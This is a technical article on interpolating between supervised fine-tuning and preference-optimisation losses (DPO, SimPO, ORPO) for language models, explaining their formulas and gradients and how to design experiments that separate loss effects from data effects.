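# Varying a training loss between likelihood and preference objectives: what it shows about the sources of alignment

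## Likelihood training, preference training and the question of what each contributes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing to produce a base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Turning a base model into an assistant that answers questions, keeps a certain tone and refuses dangerous requests takes further training, called post-training or fine-tuning.

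Two kinds of example are common in fine-tuning. One is a prompt with a good answer, which the model learns to imitate. The other is a prompt with two answers, from which the model learns to favour the better one. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Imitation uses a likelihood loss, and comparison uses a preference loss. Models trained in both ways tend to be more helpful than the base model and less willing to assist with harm, improvements that people group together as alignment. We can't tell from the usual way of building models which of these improvements come from the kind of loss and which come from the examples used with it.

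### The probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

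Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and θ is the network's weights. π stands for "policy", the field's word for a model that generates answers. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The product of hundreds of such numbers is extremely small, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token answer is about −1.02. Each additional token adds a negative number or zero, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

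### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of prompts with good answers and raises the probability of those answers. Its loss for one example is the negative log-probability of the target answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This loss is usually called cross-entropy. It would be zero if the model gave the target answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Pretraining uses the same loss. As Lambert explains, SFT changes the data and computes the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the model practises responding rather than predicting what users type.

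Cross-entropy scores each token against the exact token in the target, so an equally good answer worded differently earns no credit. Bad answers do not appear in the formula. They lose probability only indirectly, because training raises the target's probability and the probabilities of all answers must add up to 1. A bad answer that resembles the target may even gain probability.

There is another way to read the same loss, through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

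$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of P's probability to Q's. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it depends on their order. If P splits its probability evenly between two answers and Q splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.51, or 0.37 with P and Q swapped. Lambert shows that minimising cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence with the training answers as P and the model as Q, since the two quantities differ only by a constant. Researchers also use the KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a model from its starting point.

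### Preference pairs and DPO

Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The judgement may come from a person or from a strong model that rates the outputs of other models, as in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset.

To turn such judgements into a loss, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate network, the reward model, to the comparisons. It then trains the language model to write answers with a high reward, minus a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model after SFT. The penalty is needed because the reward model only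 approximates what people want, and when the language model moves far from its starting point, its answers can receive a high reward without being good.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without the reward model. The derivation begins with a known result. For any reward, the model that best solves the RLHF problem gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e to the power r/β and rescaled so that everything adds up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt compete, the extra term cancels. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. With y_c for the chosen answer, y_r for the rejected one and Δ for the log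 of the ratio, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)] \big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The preference loss depends on how much the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have changed since training began. The margin is the chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's, and the loss falls as the margin grows. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. Suppose that later the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 1 and the rejected answer's has fallen by 4. With β at 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, because the loss depends only on the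 difference. Under cross-entropy, the loss always rises when the chosen answer becomes less probable.

The two losses are still related. The gradient of DPO, which the optimiser uses to update the weights, has one term that raises the probability of the chosen answer, as SFT would, and another that lowers the probability of the rejected answer. A factor multiplies both terms and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, so pairs the model already gets right have little further influence.

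### SimPO

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model too. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, pointed out that a model writes its answers using its own probabilities alone, so DPO improves one quantity in training while generation depends on another. In their DPO runs, only about half of the training pairs ended up with the chosen answer more probable per token than the rejected one. Their alternative scores each answer directly by its average log-probability per token:

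$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

The scale β sets how strongly a difference in scores counts, and the target margin γ is the lead the chosen answer should have. Suppose the chosen answer has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −60, and the rejected answer has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected answer has the higher total log-probability, but the chosen answer has the higher log-probability per token, at −0.6 against −1.0. If β is 2 and γ is 1, β scales the per-token lead of 0.4 to 0.8, which is short of the target. The loss is about 0.80, so training continues to widen the gap. Meng and colleagues found that β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well.

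Nothing in SimPO's loss ties the model to its starting point, but Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence from it after training. They credit a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) interpret the division by length and the fixed margin as practical substitutes for the missing reference model. In DPO, the reference model's log-probabilities offset much of the effect of length and supply a margin that differs from pair to pair. Without them, SimPO needs an explicit correction for length and uses one constant margin for all pairs.

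### Why an ordinary pipeline cannot separate loss from data

Developers usually run the two kinds of training one after the other, on different data. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert describes, begins with SFT on about a million examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. It then uses preference training on about a million pairs of answers, including some from the model itself. Lambert reports that this second stage makes the model a good deal chattier. The preference loss, the new answers or both could be responsible.

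In one of the SimPO experiments, Meng and colleagues trained the base model Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of about 200,000 conversations, and then trained the resulting model on UltraFeedback with various preference losses. They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. After a correction for length, the SFT model won 8.4% of the comparisons, the DPO model 15.1% and the SimPO model 21.5%. The DPO and SimPO scores allow a direct comparison of losses, because both models had the same starting point and were trained on the same pairs. The DPO model's gain over the SFT model is harder to attribute to the loss, because only the DPO model had trained on UltraFeedback, and part of the gain might have come from plain imitation of that dataset's chosen answers. This is not a flaw in the study, which was meant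 to compare preference losses with one another.

In one set of experiments, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, used UltraFeedback for both stages so that no knowledge could come from UltraChat. They also tuned the learning rate and the scale β for every preference loss they compared, and found that no method then clearly beat DPO. That result is hard to reconcile with SimPO's lead of more than six points, though the models and settings differ. It suggests that differences in how much effort researchers put into tuning each method can produce a gap that looks like a property of the loss.

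Lambert gives a practitioners' rule of thumb that "data usually dominates small algorithmic differences." He is referring to differences among DPO-like losses, which all contrast a good answer with a bad one, so the rule doesn't cover the change to a loss without that contrast. He also holds that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction tuning does. Both views may well be right, but the evidence for the second comes largely from pipelines in which the RLHF stage also used its own data.

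### Loss effect, data effect and interaction

Separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the data requires a crossed experiment. Suppose researchers have two datasets of preference pairs, A and B, and train four copies of one model, one for each combination of loss and dataset. The likelihood loss uses only the chosen answers. The researchers then measure how often each copy shows each of three behaviours. All the figures below are invented.

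| Behaviour (% of test prompts) | Likelihood loss, data A | Preference loss, data A | Likelihood loss, data B | Preference loss, data B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Keeps a warm tone | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Admits uncertainty | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

Refusal depends only on the loss. Switching from the likelihood loss to the preference loss adds 30 points on either dataset, and switching datasets adds nothing. Warmth depends only on the dataset. For admitting uncertainty, the loss and the dataset interact, because the preference loss adds 30 points on dataset B and none on dataset A. The size of the interaction is the difference between those two loss effects, here 30 points. Averaging them would give 15 points, which is wrong for both datasets.

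An ordinary pipeline fills in only two of the four cells, the likelihood loss on dataset A and the preference loss on dataset B. Those cells contain 40 and 70 in all three rows, so someone who saw only the pipeline's results could not tell that the three identical improvements had different causes. In a real pipeline, the second stage also starts from the model trained in the first, which makes the causes even harder to separate.

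Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that the gaps they did find between preference losses arose from how each loss interacts with biases in the data that differ from prompt to prompt, and that the gaps appeared mainly on tasks of moderate difficulty. However, percentages near the top of the scale can exaggerate an interaction. If SFT on one dataset already brings refusals to 98%, a preference loss can add at most two percentage points, and the interaction in the table will be partly a ceiling effect.

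Deciding what counts as "the same data" is also difficult. A preference loss uses rejected answers, while SFT on the same file discards them. A loss effect, as the table defines it, therefore includes whatever the model learns from seeing bad answers, which could equally be called information in the data. Two runs count as matched here if they have the same file of pairs available, whether or not the loss uses all of it.

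The convention works for fixed data, meaning answers that exist before training starts. It works less well for on-policy data, which strictly means that the current version of the model writes every answer during training, as in most reinforcement learning. People who work on preference training use the term more loosely, for answers from the checkpoint at which preference training begins. In a second SimPO setup, for instance, Meng and colleagues generated the data once. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and they kept the best and the worst according to a separate scoring model. Under the strict definition there is no single dataset to hold constant, because two losses push the model towards different answers and so create different data.

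One solution is to treat the source of the answers as a separate factor. *RL's Razor* (2025) did this in a study of forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. It compared on-policy and fixed data, each with and without an objective that uses bad answers. The two fixed-data conditions were SFT, which does not use bad answers, and SimPO, which does. Forgetting depended on the source of the data, and using bad answers made little difference. It is also unsafe to treat answers from the initial model as equivalent to on-policy data. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), SFT on such answers still caused severe forgetting, while SFT on answers collected during a reinforcement learning run caused less.

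The stability of a loss can also depend on the data source. Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from an objective that rewards variety instead of closeness to a reference model. When they applied that objective on-policy to summarisation, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, training often raised the reward model's score while real quality fell. They suspect that a fixed dataset itself restrains a loss with no reference model, which would be an interaction in the table's sense. They ran each setting only once, so the experiments don't confirm this.

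### What a graded design adds

The crossed table compares two losses, so it can show only whether a behaviour differs between them. Researchers can also train on a weighted sum of a likelihood loss and a preference loss, with a mixing weight ω that is 1 for pure SFT and 0 for pure preference training. A graded design trains models at several values of ω and keeps the data, the starting model and the length of training the same.

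The earlier refusal rates of 40% for likelihood training and 70% for preference training are consistent with several patterns at intermediate values of ω. If the rate at ω = 0.5 is 55%, refusal rises in step with the share of the preference loss. If it is already 69% at ω = 0.9, there is a threshold, and a small share of the preference loss produces nearly all of the increase. A developer could then train mostly by imitation with little reduction in refusal. If the rate is 80% at ω = 0.5, the best setting lies between the endpoints, and comparing only the endpoints would miss it. Equal endpoints can mislead even more, because rates of 40% at both would suggest that the loss has no effect, even if the rate rose to 60% in between.

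Related hyperparameters can have intermediate optima. When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin, the quality of the answers improved at first and then declined. A behaviour that stays flat over the whole range of ω, on more than one dataset, is therefore a much stronger candidate for a data effect than one that is only known to be equal at the two ends. The second dataset matters as much as the intermediate settings, because a sweep on a single dataset, however fine, cannot reveal an interaction between the loss and the data.

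Few researchers have varied the balance between likelihood and preference losses to learn what each contributes. Many have varied it to tune a method. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, tried four weights on the preference term of two mixed losses, together with three learning rates, to find each method's best configuration. This is a sensible way to choose a setting, but it is poorly suited to showing how behavior changes with the weight, because the learning rate may change too and the score used to choose the best configuration may have little to do with refusals or honesty. Matched comparisons of pure SFT with pure preference training are less affected by these problems, but they cover only the two extremes.

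## How a loss is varied between the two, and what the mixing weight changes

The simplest way to train a model between the two extremes is to add the losses together and choose how much each one counts. Most published mixtures start from a preference loss and add the likelihood loss with a multiplier λ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Both terms use the same file of preference pairs, with the chosen answer as the SFT target. Setting λ to 0 gives pure preference training. No finite λ gives pure SFT, although a large one comes close. A sweep is easier to run with weights that add up to 1:

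$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Dividing the first formula by 1 + λ gives the second, so λ = ω/(1−ω) and ω = λ/(1+λ). λ values of 0.25, 1 and 9 correspond to ω values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The division also shrinks the gradient by a factor of 1 + λ. Adam, the usual optimiser, cancels most of that change because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. With plain gradient descent, the learning rate would have to be multiplied by 1 + λ to compensate.

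Sarangi and Sinha's *Learning from Failures* (2026) used the second form and is one of the few studies to vary the weight in steps. They fine-tuned a small language model that finds passages for a search query by writing short identifiers for them. They increased ω from 0 to 8/9 in steps of one ninth, tried five target margins at each intermediate step, and added a pure SFT run at ω = 1 as a common endpoint.

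### The same letter on opposite terms

Papers differ in which loss term they multiply by λ. The table below covers six mixed losses, most of which Meng and colleagues used as baselines for SimPO. The last column gives the likelihood loss's share of the total weight when λ is 0.1.

| Loss | What the preference term compares | λ multiplies | ω when λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF (ranking responses from human feedback) | Average log-probabilities | Likelihood term | 0.09 |
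| SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration) | Total log-probabilities | Likelihood term | 0.09 |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | Total log-probabilities | Likelihood term | 0.09 |
| SimPO + SFT | Average log-probabilities | Likelihood term | 0.09 |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Odds of the two answers | Preference term | 0.91 |
| ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) | Odds of each answer separately | Preference term | 0.91 |

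Setting λ = 0.1 puts about nine-tenths of the loss's weight on preference training in SLiC-HF, but on imitation in ORPO. When λ multiplies the preference term, as in ORPO, the imitation term's share of the weight is ω = 1/(1+λ). Gorbatovski and colleagues tried four values of λ on ORPO and ASFT, from 0.1 to 1.0. These correspond to ω from 0.91 down to 0.5, so they all fall in the half of the range nearer to SFT.

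Other letters also have more than one meaning. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that some code uses "beta" for the weight on a loss term, while in DPO and SimPO β scales the scores inside the preference loss. In R-DPO, another variant, α is a penalty on length. Only the formula shows whether a large value favours the likelihood or the preference objective.

### What ORPO and ASFT mix

ORPO and ASFT use odds in place of log-probabilities. Let p be an answer's typical probability per token, that is, e raised to its average log-probability. The odds are p/(1−p), so a p of 0.4 gives odds of 0.67. With p_c and o_c for the chosen answer and p_r and o_r for the rejected one, the two losses are:

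$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_c - \lambda \log \sigma(\log o_c - \log o_r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log p_c - \lambda\,[\log \sigma(\log o_c) + \log \sigma(-\log o_r)]$$

Applying σ to the log of the odds gives back p, so ASFT simplifies to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log p_c - \lambda \log(1-p_r)$$

In the simplified formula, ASFT's preference term contains the full likelihood loss, −log p_c. Removing the separate SFT term leaves that loss in place, so no setting of λ gives a loss that only compares answers.

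Gorbatovski and colleagues find the same −log p_c inside ORPO's preference term and suggest that the separate SFT term may be redundant in both methods. Their algebra for ORPO is right, but another term in the expansion offsets the likelihood part. Suppose p_c falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while p_r falls from 0.3 to 0.1. ORPO's preference term improves from 0.50 to 0.23, because it depends only on the ratio of the odds, while ASFT's gets slightly worse, from 1.27 to 1.31. Removing the SFT term therefore leaves ORPO with a true preference loss but leaves ASFT with a mixture of likelihood and preference.

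### Paths that do not add two losses

Researchers can also leave the preference loss whole and change how much the rejected answer counts in it. A simple version puts a weight κ on the rejected answer in DPO, where Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_\kappa = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \kappa\,\Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

When the weight κ on the rejected answer is 1, the loss is DPO. At κ = 0 the rejected answer drops out of the loss, but the result still differs from SFT. The push on the chosen answer weakens as that answer becomes more probable, whereas SFT gives each unit of log-probability the same weight throughout training. When κ is not 1, part of DPO's justification also fails, because the term that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and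 colleagues, 2026) names DPO-Shift and BDPO as methods that limit or rebalance the rejected answer's influence. KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, has a separate weight for each label.

A less obvious path runs through the number of rejected answers. In Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, the starting point is a likelihood loss whose normalising constant, a sum over every possible answer, is too large to compute. They estimate the sum from a sample. With M rejected answers as the sample, the loss becomes:

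$$\mathcal{L}_M = -\log \frac{e^{\beta \Delta(y_c)}}{e^{\beta \Delta(y_c)} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\beta \Delta(y_i)}}$$

With a single rejected answer, this is exactly DPO. More rejected answers give a better estimate of the sum. If β is 1 and the rejected answers are random samples from the reference model, the average of e^Δ over them approaches 1 as their number grows, because it estimates the sum of the trained model's probabilities over all answers, which is 1. The denominator then hardly depends on the model, which leaves the SFT loss plus a constant. In this special case, DPO is a rough, one-sample version of likelihood training.

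The result shows that the two losses are more closely related than their formulas suggest, but it has limited use for varying the loss in an experiment. DPO usually runs with a β far below 1, and people choose rejected answers because they are bad, not at random. Each step between the two losses also adds new answers to the training data, which is supposed to stay fixed while the loss varies.

The weight can also change during training. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, began with all the weight on a small set of labelled pairs and gradually moved it to a large set of single answers, originally collected for SFT. They used a preference loss on the single answers too, guessing whether each was a winner or a loser by comparing its score with a threshold, so the shift was not from preference training to imitation. The λ in their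 formula is the speed at which the weight on the labelled pairs decays.

### Why SimPO suits mixing

SimPO is a preference loss. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which likelihood training also raises, but the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less probable, and no choice of β or γ turns it into SFT. Varying the loss between the two objectives requires an explicit SFT term.

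With that term added, the mixture is unusually easy to analyse because both parts of the loss depend only on the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Cross-entropy, averaged over the tokens of the chosen answer, is the negative of SimPO's score for that answer.

DPO adds a third number, the reference model's preference between the two answers, which makes the balance of a mixture harder to control. Yuan and colleagues give an example with β at 1. The reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 3 lower than for the rejected one, and training has reduced the deficit to 1. The trained model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, yet the factor by which DPO scales the gradient has already dropped to 0.12. Without a reference model, it would be 0.73. In a mixture of DPO and SFT, the preference term would therefore weaken early on this pair,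 leaving mostly imitation.

Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues tested three possible reference models on UltraFeedback, and even the one trained with SimPO gave the rejected answer a higher total log-probability in about 45% of pairs. Longer answers tend to have lower totals, so some of these cases may reflect length more than quality.

Dropping the reference model carries risks. Yuan and colleagues regard it as a stabilising influence and propose to ignore it only on the pairs it ranks wrongly. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO, which has no reference model, could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers get worse, and they describe an SFT term as one protection against this. But an SFT term does not replace the reference model, because it pulls the model towards the chosen answers in the dataset, which may be very different from anything the starting model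 would have written.

### The gradient of the mixture

The gradient shows how strongly training pushes each answer's probability up or down. Write a_c and a_r for the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The mixed loss for one pair is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\omega)\log \sigma\big(\beta(a_c - a_r) - \gamma\big) - \omega\, a_c$$

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). Here −z is the target margin minus the scaled gap, so define:

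$$s = \sigma\big(\gamma - \beta(a_c - a_r)\big)$$

This number lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when the model ranks the pair badly and near 0 when the gap comfortably exceeds the target. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two scores are:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_c} = -\big[\omega + (1-\omega)\beta s\big], \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_r} = (1-\omega)\beta s$$

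Gradient descent pushes the probability of the chosen answer up with strength ω + (1−ω)βs and that of the rejected answer down with strength (1−ω)βs. The preference loss contributes equally to both pushes, and the SFT loss adds a constant ω to the first.

Suppose β = 2, γ = 1 and ω = 0.5, and that early in training the average log-probabilities are −1.0 for the chosen answer and −1.2 for the rejected one. The gap is 0.2, so s = σ(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.65. The push up is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.65 ≈ 1.15, and the push down is 0.65. Later in training, suppose the log-probabilities are −0.6 and −2.6. The gap is now 2, so s has dropped to σ(−3) ≈ 0.05, the push up to 0.55 and the push down to 0.05. The loss has become almost pure SFT for this pair, although the mixing weight has not changed.

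The same calculation for other mixing weights gives:

| ω | Early: chosen up | Early: rejected down | Late: chosen up | Late: rejected down | SFT's share of the upward push, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0%, 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 8%, 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 44%, 91% |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 87%, 99% |
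| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100%, 100% |

Even at ω = 0.1, SFT supplies more than half of the push to raise the preferred response's probability once the model has learned the pair. With ω fixed, the training signal therefore shifts towards imitation over time, so a long run has a different balance of objectives from a short run at the same ω. The balance also differs between pairs at any moment, because easy pairs receive mostly SFT while pairs the model still gets wrong receive a strong preference signal. Mislabelled pairs are likely to be among those it gets wrong, so they may keep receiving that signal longest.

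The target margin controls when the drift begins, because s passes through one half when the gap equals γ/β. In the example that happens at a gap of 0.5, and doubling γ to 2 would move it to 1, keeping the comparison active for longer. Sarangi and Sinha used a hinge loss, which gives the comparison full strength until the gap reaches the target and none afterwards, so the drift in their mixtures is a sudden switch for each pair. With their smallest target, 0.1, the comparison switches off almost as soon as the model ranks a pair correctly. With their largest, 10, it can stay on throughout training. Varying ω at only one margin would not show this effect of the target.

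These strengths measure how hard the loss pushes on each score, not how far the score moves. Both scores depend on the same network weights, so lowering a rejected answer's score can also lower the score of a chosen answer that resembles it.

### What else moves with the dial

A graded design is meant to change only the mixing weight, but several other things can change the balance between the likelihood and preference objectives or affect the outcome. Each needs its own control.

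The balance between the two losses also depends on the scale β, because the preference loss pushes with strength βs. In *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model to grade learners' pronunciation. They added cross-entropy to SimPO because the model sometimes departed from its instructions after training with SimPO alone. Their λ of 0.1 gives an ω of 0.09, which puts most of the weight on the preference loss. If their cross-entropy was an average over tokens, as is usual, it still pushed the chosen answer up about twice as hard as the preference loss did, because β was also 0.1 and, with s near one half, the preference loss pushed with a strength of only about 0.05. With a β of 2, the same balance would require an ω of 0.67. Researchers should therefore keep β and γ fixed along the path, record the average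 value of s during training, and repeat at least part of the sweep at another β.

Changing the learning rate can affect results as much as changing the loss. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the SimPO loss at several learning rates. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model won 44.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 77.0% on grade-school mathematics. Doubling the rate raised the win rate to 53.7% but lowered the mathematics score to 57.4%. Similar changes had little effect on Gemma 2 9B, so a learning rate that is safe for one model may not suit another.

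The best learning rate may depend on the mixing weight ω, so using one rate for every ω does not ensure a fair comparison. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained ORPO from an SFT checkpoint, the best rate was 10⁻⁶ with the SFT term and 5 × 10⁻⁷ without it. But tuning the rate separately for each ω changes the loss and the learning rate together, which makes their effects hard to separate. It is better to run the same small grid of learning rates at every ω and report all the results. If a behaviour changes with ω at every learning rate, the loss is a more plausible cause.

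Summing log-probabilities instead of averaging them can shift the balance much further. In the formula that Meng and colleagues give for SimPO with an SFT term, the preference part uses averages and the SFT part uses the total log-probability of the chosen answer. The total is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so for a 200-token answer, a λ of 0.1 pushes the average up with strength 20. The preference part can contribute at most β, usually 2 or 2.5 in their experiments. The nominal ω is 0.09, but getting the same balance with an averaged SFT term would take an ω of 0.95. The balance also varies between examples, because longer answers receive more SFT. Averaging both parts within each answer removes the problem. The code is worth checking as well as the formula, because many programs average over all the tokens in a batch, which again gives long answers more weight.

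The runs may also end at different distances from the starting model. At ω = 0 both pushes almost vanish once the model has learned a pair, while at ω = 1 the push on the chosen answer stays at full strength. After the same number of steps, one model may have changed more than the other, and if it has forgotten old skills, the cause could be the amount of change rather than the kind. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted model quality against KL divergence from a reference model, which allows comparisons at equal distance. A graded study can do the same by saving checkpoints throughout each run. It should still report results at equal numbers of steps, because part of a loss's effect may be to move the model further, and matching on distance would hide that.

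With only one run at each setting, differences between settings could be due to chance. In the tables of Meng and colleagues, the standard deviation of an AlpacaEval 2 win rate is usually between 0.9 and 1.4 points. That figure reflects the limited number of test questions, not the variation from retraining with another random seed. A two-point peak in the middle of a sweep could easily be noise, especially if it was chosen afterwards as the best of ten settings. Sarangi and Sinha averaged over three seeds and found standard errors of about 0.001, on rewards mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. Three seeds are enough to reveal an unstable setting, but they give only a rough estimate of the error.

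The hardest problem to remove is that SFT discards the rejected answers, so the last step, to ω = 1, removes data as well as the comparison. The loss doesn't jump there, because the weight on the rejected answers shrinks steadily as ω rises. Every increase in ω therefore changes both the form of the objective and the influence of half the dataset.

Two extra conditions would help separate the effect of the preference loss from the effect of the rejected answers. The first is SFT on both answers, with a label in the prompt that marks each one as good or bad, and a request for a good answer at test time. The model then learns from the rejected answers without a preference loss. The second is preference training in which answers to unrelated prompts replace the rejected ones. This keeps the comparison but removes most of the information about plausible mistakes. If a behaviour still appears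 under the second condition, the details of the rejected answers probably did not cause it. Neither control is perfect, because the label changes the prompt and unrelated answers are much easier to reject.

### When two preference losses are the same

A sweep also requires choosing a preference loss, and some losses with different names are mathematically the same. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, provides a test for this. It applies to losses that depend on a margin between two complete answers.

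1. Write the loss as a function of the margin.
2. Check that the margin is a difference between two scores, one for each answer. For any three answers a, b and c, the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a must then add up to zero.
3. Check that any extra weight on a pair depends only on the prompt and not on the particular answers.
4. Check that the final function always moves in one direction as the margin grows.
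5. Shift the scores so that they sum to zero, which removes an arbitrary constant, and compare the resulting forms.

Gaikwad's worked example compares DPO with self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which comes from a two-player game rather than a reward model. After simplification, SPPO's margin has the same four terms as DPO's in a different order. Of the 33 methods Gaikwad examined, 25 passed the checks. Those 25 reduced to 14 distinct forms, and ten methods shared DPO's form.

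GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, fails at the third step because it rescales each reward by the spread of rewards in its batch. In Gaikwad's example, two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 have a margin of 2.0 after rescaling when they are alone in the batch. Adding two worse answers reduces that margin to about 0.9, even though the first two rewards are unchanged.

The weighted version of DPO described earlier fails at the second step whenever κ differs from 1. With κ at 0.5 and three answers whose scores are 1, 2 and 3, the margins around the cycle add up to 3. Mixtures with SFT fail at the first step. Raising both answers' log-probabilities by the same amount lowers the SFT loss but leaves the margin unchanged, so the mixed loss cannot be written as a function of the margin alone.

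Equivalence in this sense is fairly weak. Equivalent losses rank any two answers the same way and have the same optimum, but Gaikwad notes that their gradients can differ, and so can the models they produce in a training run of ordinary length. Whether two methods count as equivalent also depends on which parts of them are compared. Gaikwad places SimPO and ORPO in the same class, but treats ORPO's objective there as only a comparison of odds. The full ORPO loss also includes an SFT term, which Gaikwad mentions elsewhere, so it is not equivalent to SimPO.

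In a graded design, the scale of the preference loss can matter, even though it rightly does not count as a difference under the test. Multiplying the loss by ten does not change its optimum, so the two versions are equivalent when used alone. In an equal mixture with SFT, however, the larger version reduces the likelihood share from 50% to about 9%. Two studies could therefore use equivalent preference losses and the same values of ω, yet test different parts of the range between likelihood and preference.

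## What theory predicts along the path

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the training data contain one preference pair in which the first answer beat the second. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, used this case to show that likelihood training and preference training can end in very different places. The reference model gives the answers probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If π₁ and π₂ are the trained model's probabilities for the first two answers, the DPO loss is:

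$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{0.3\,\pi_2}{0.2\,\pi_1}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss approaches zero as π₂ approaches zero, no matter how the remaining probability is split between the first and third answers, as long as the first still has some of it.

| Model | Answer 1 (chosen) | Answer 2 (rejected) | Answer 3 (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
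| One model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The only model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the chosen answer has lost probability, an effect called likelihood displacement, and a third answer that never appeared in the data has gained it. Whether this does harm depends on how good the third answer is. Yin and colleagues expect SFT to be enough when the chosen answer is verifiably right, as with code that passes every test. When a better answer may exist, such as a faster program that nobody has written, they expect DPO after SFT to do better, because probability can move to that program. But nothing in the formula favours a better third answer over a worse one.

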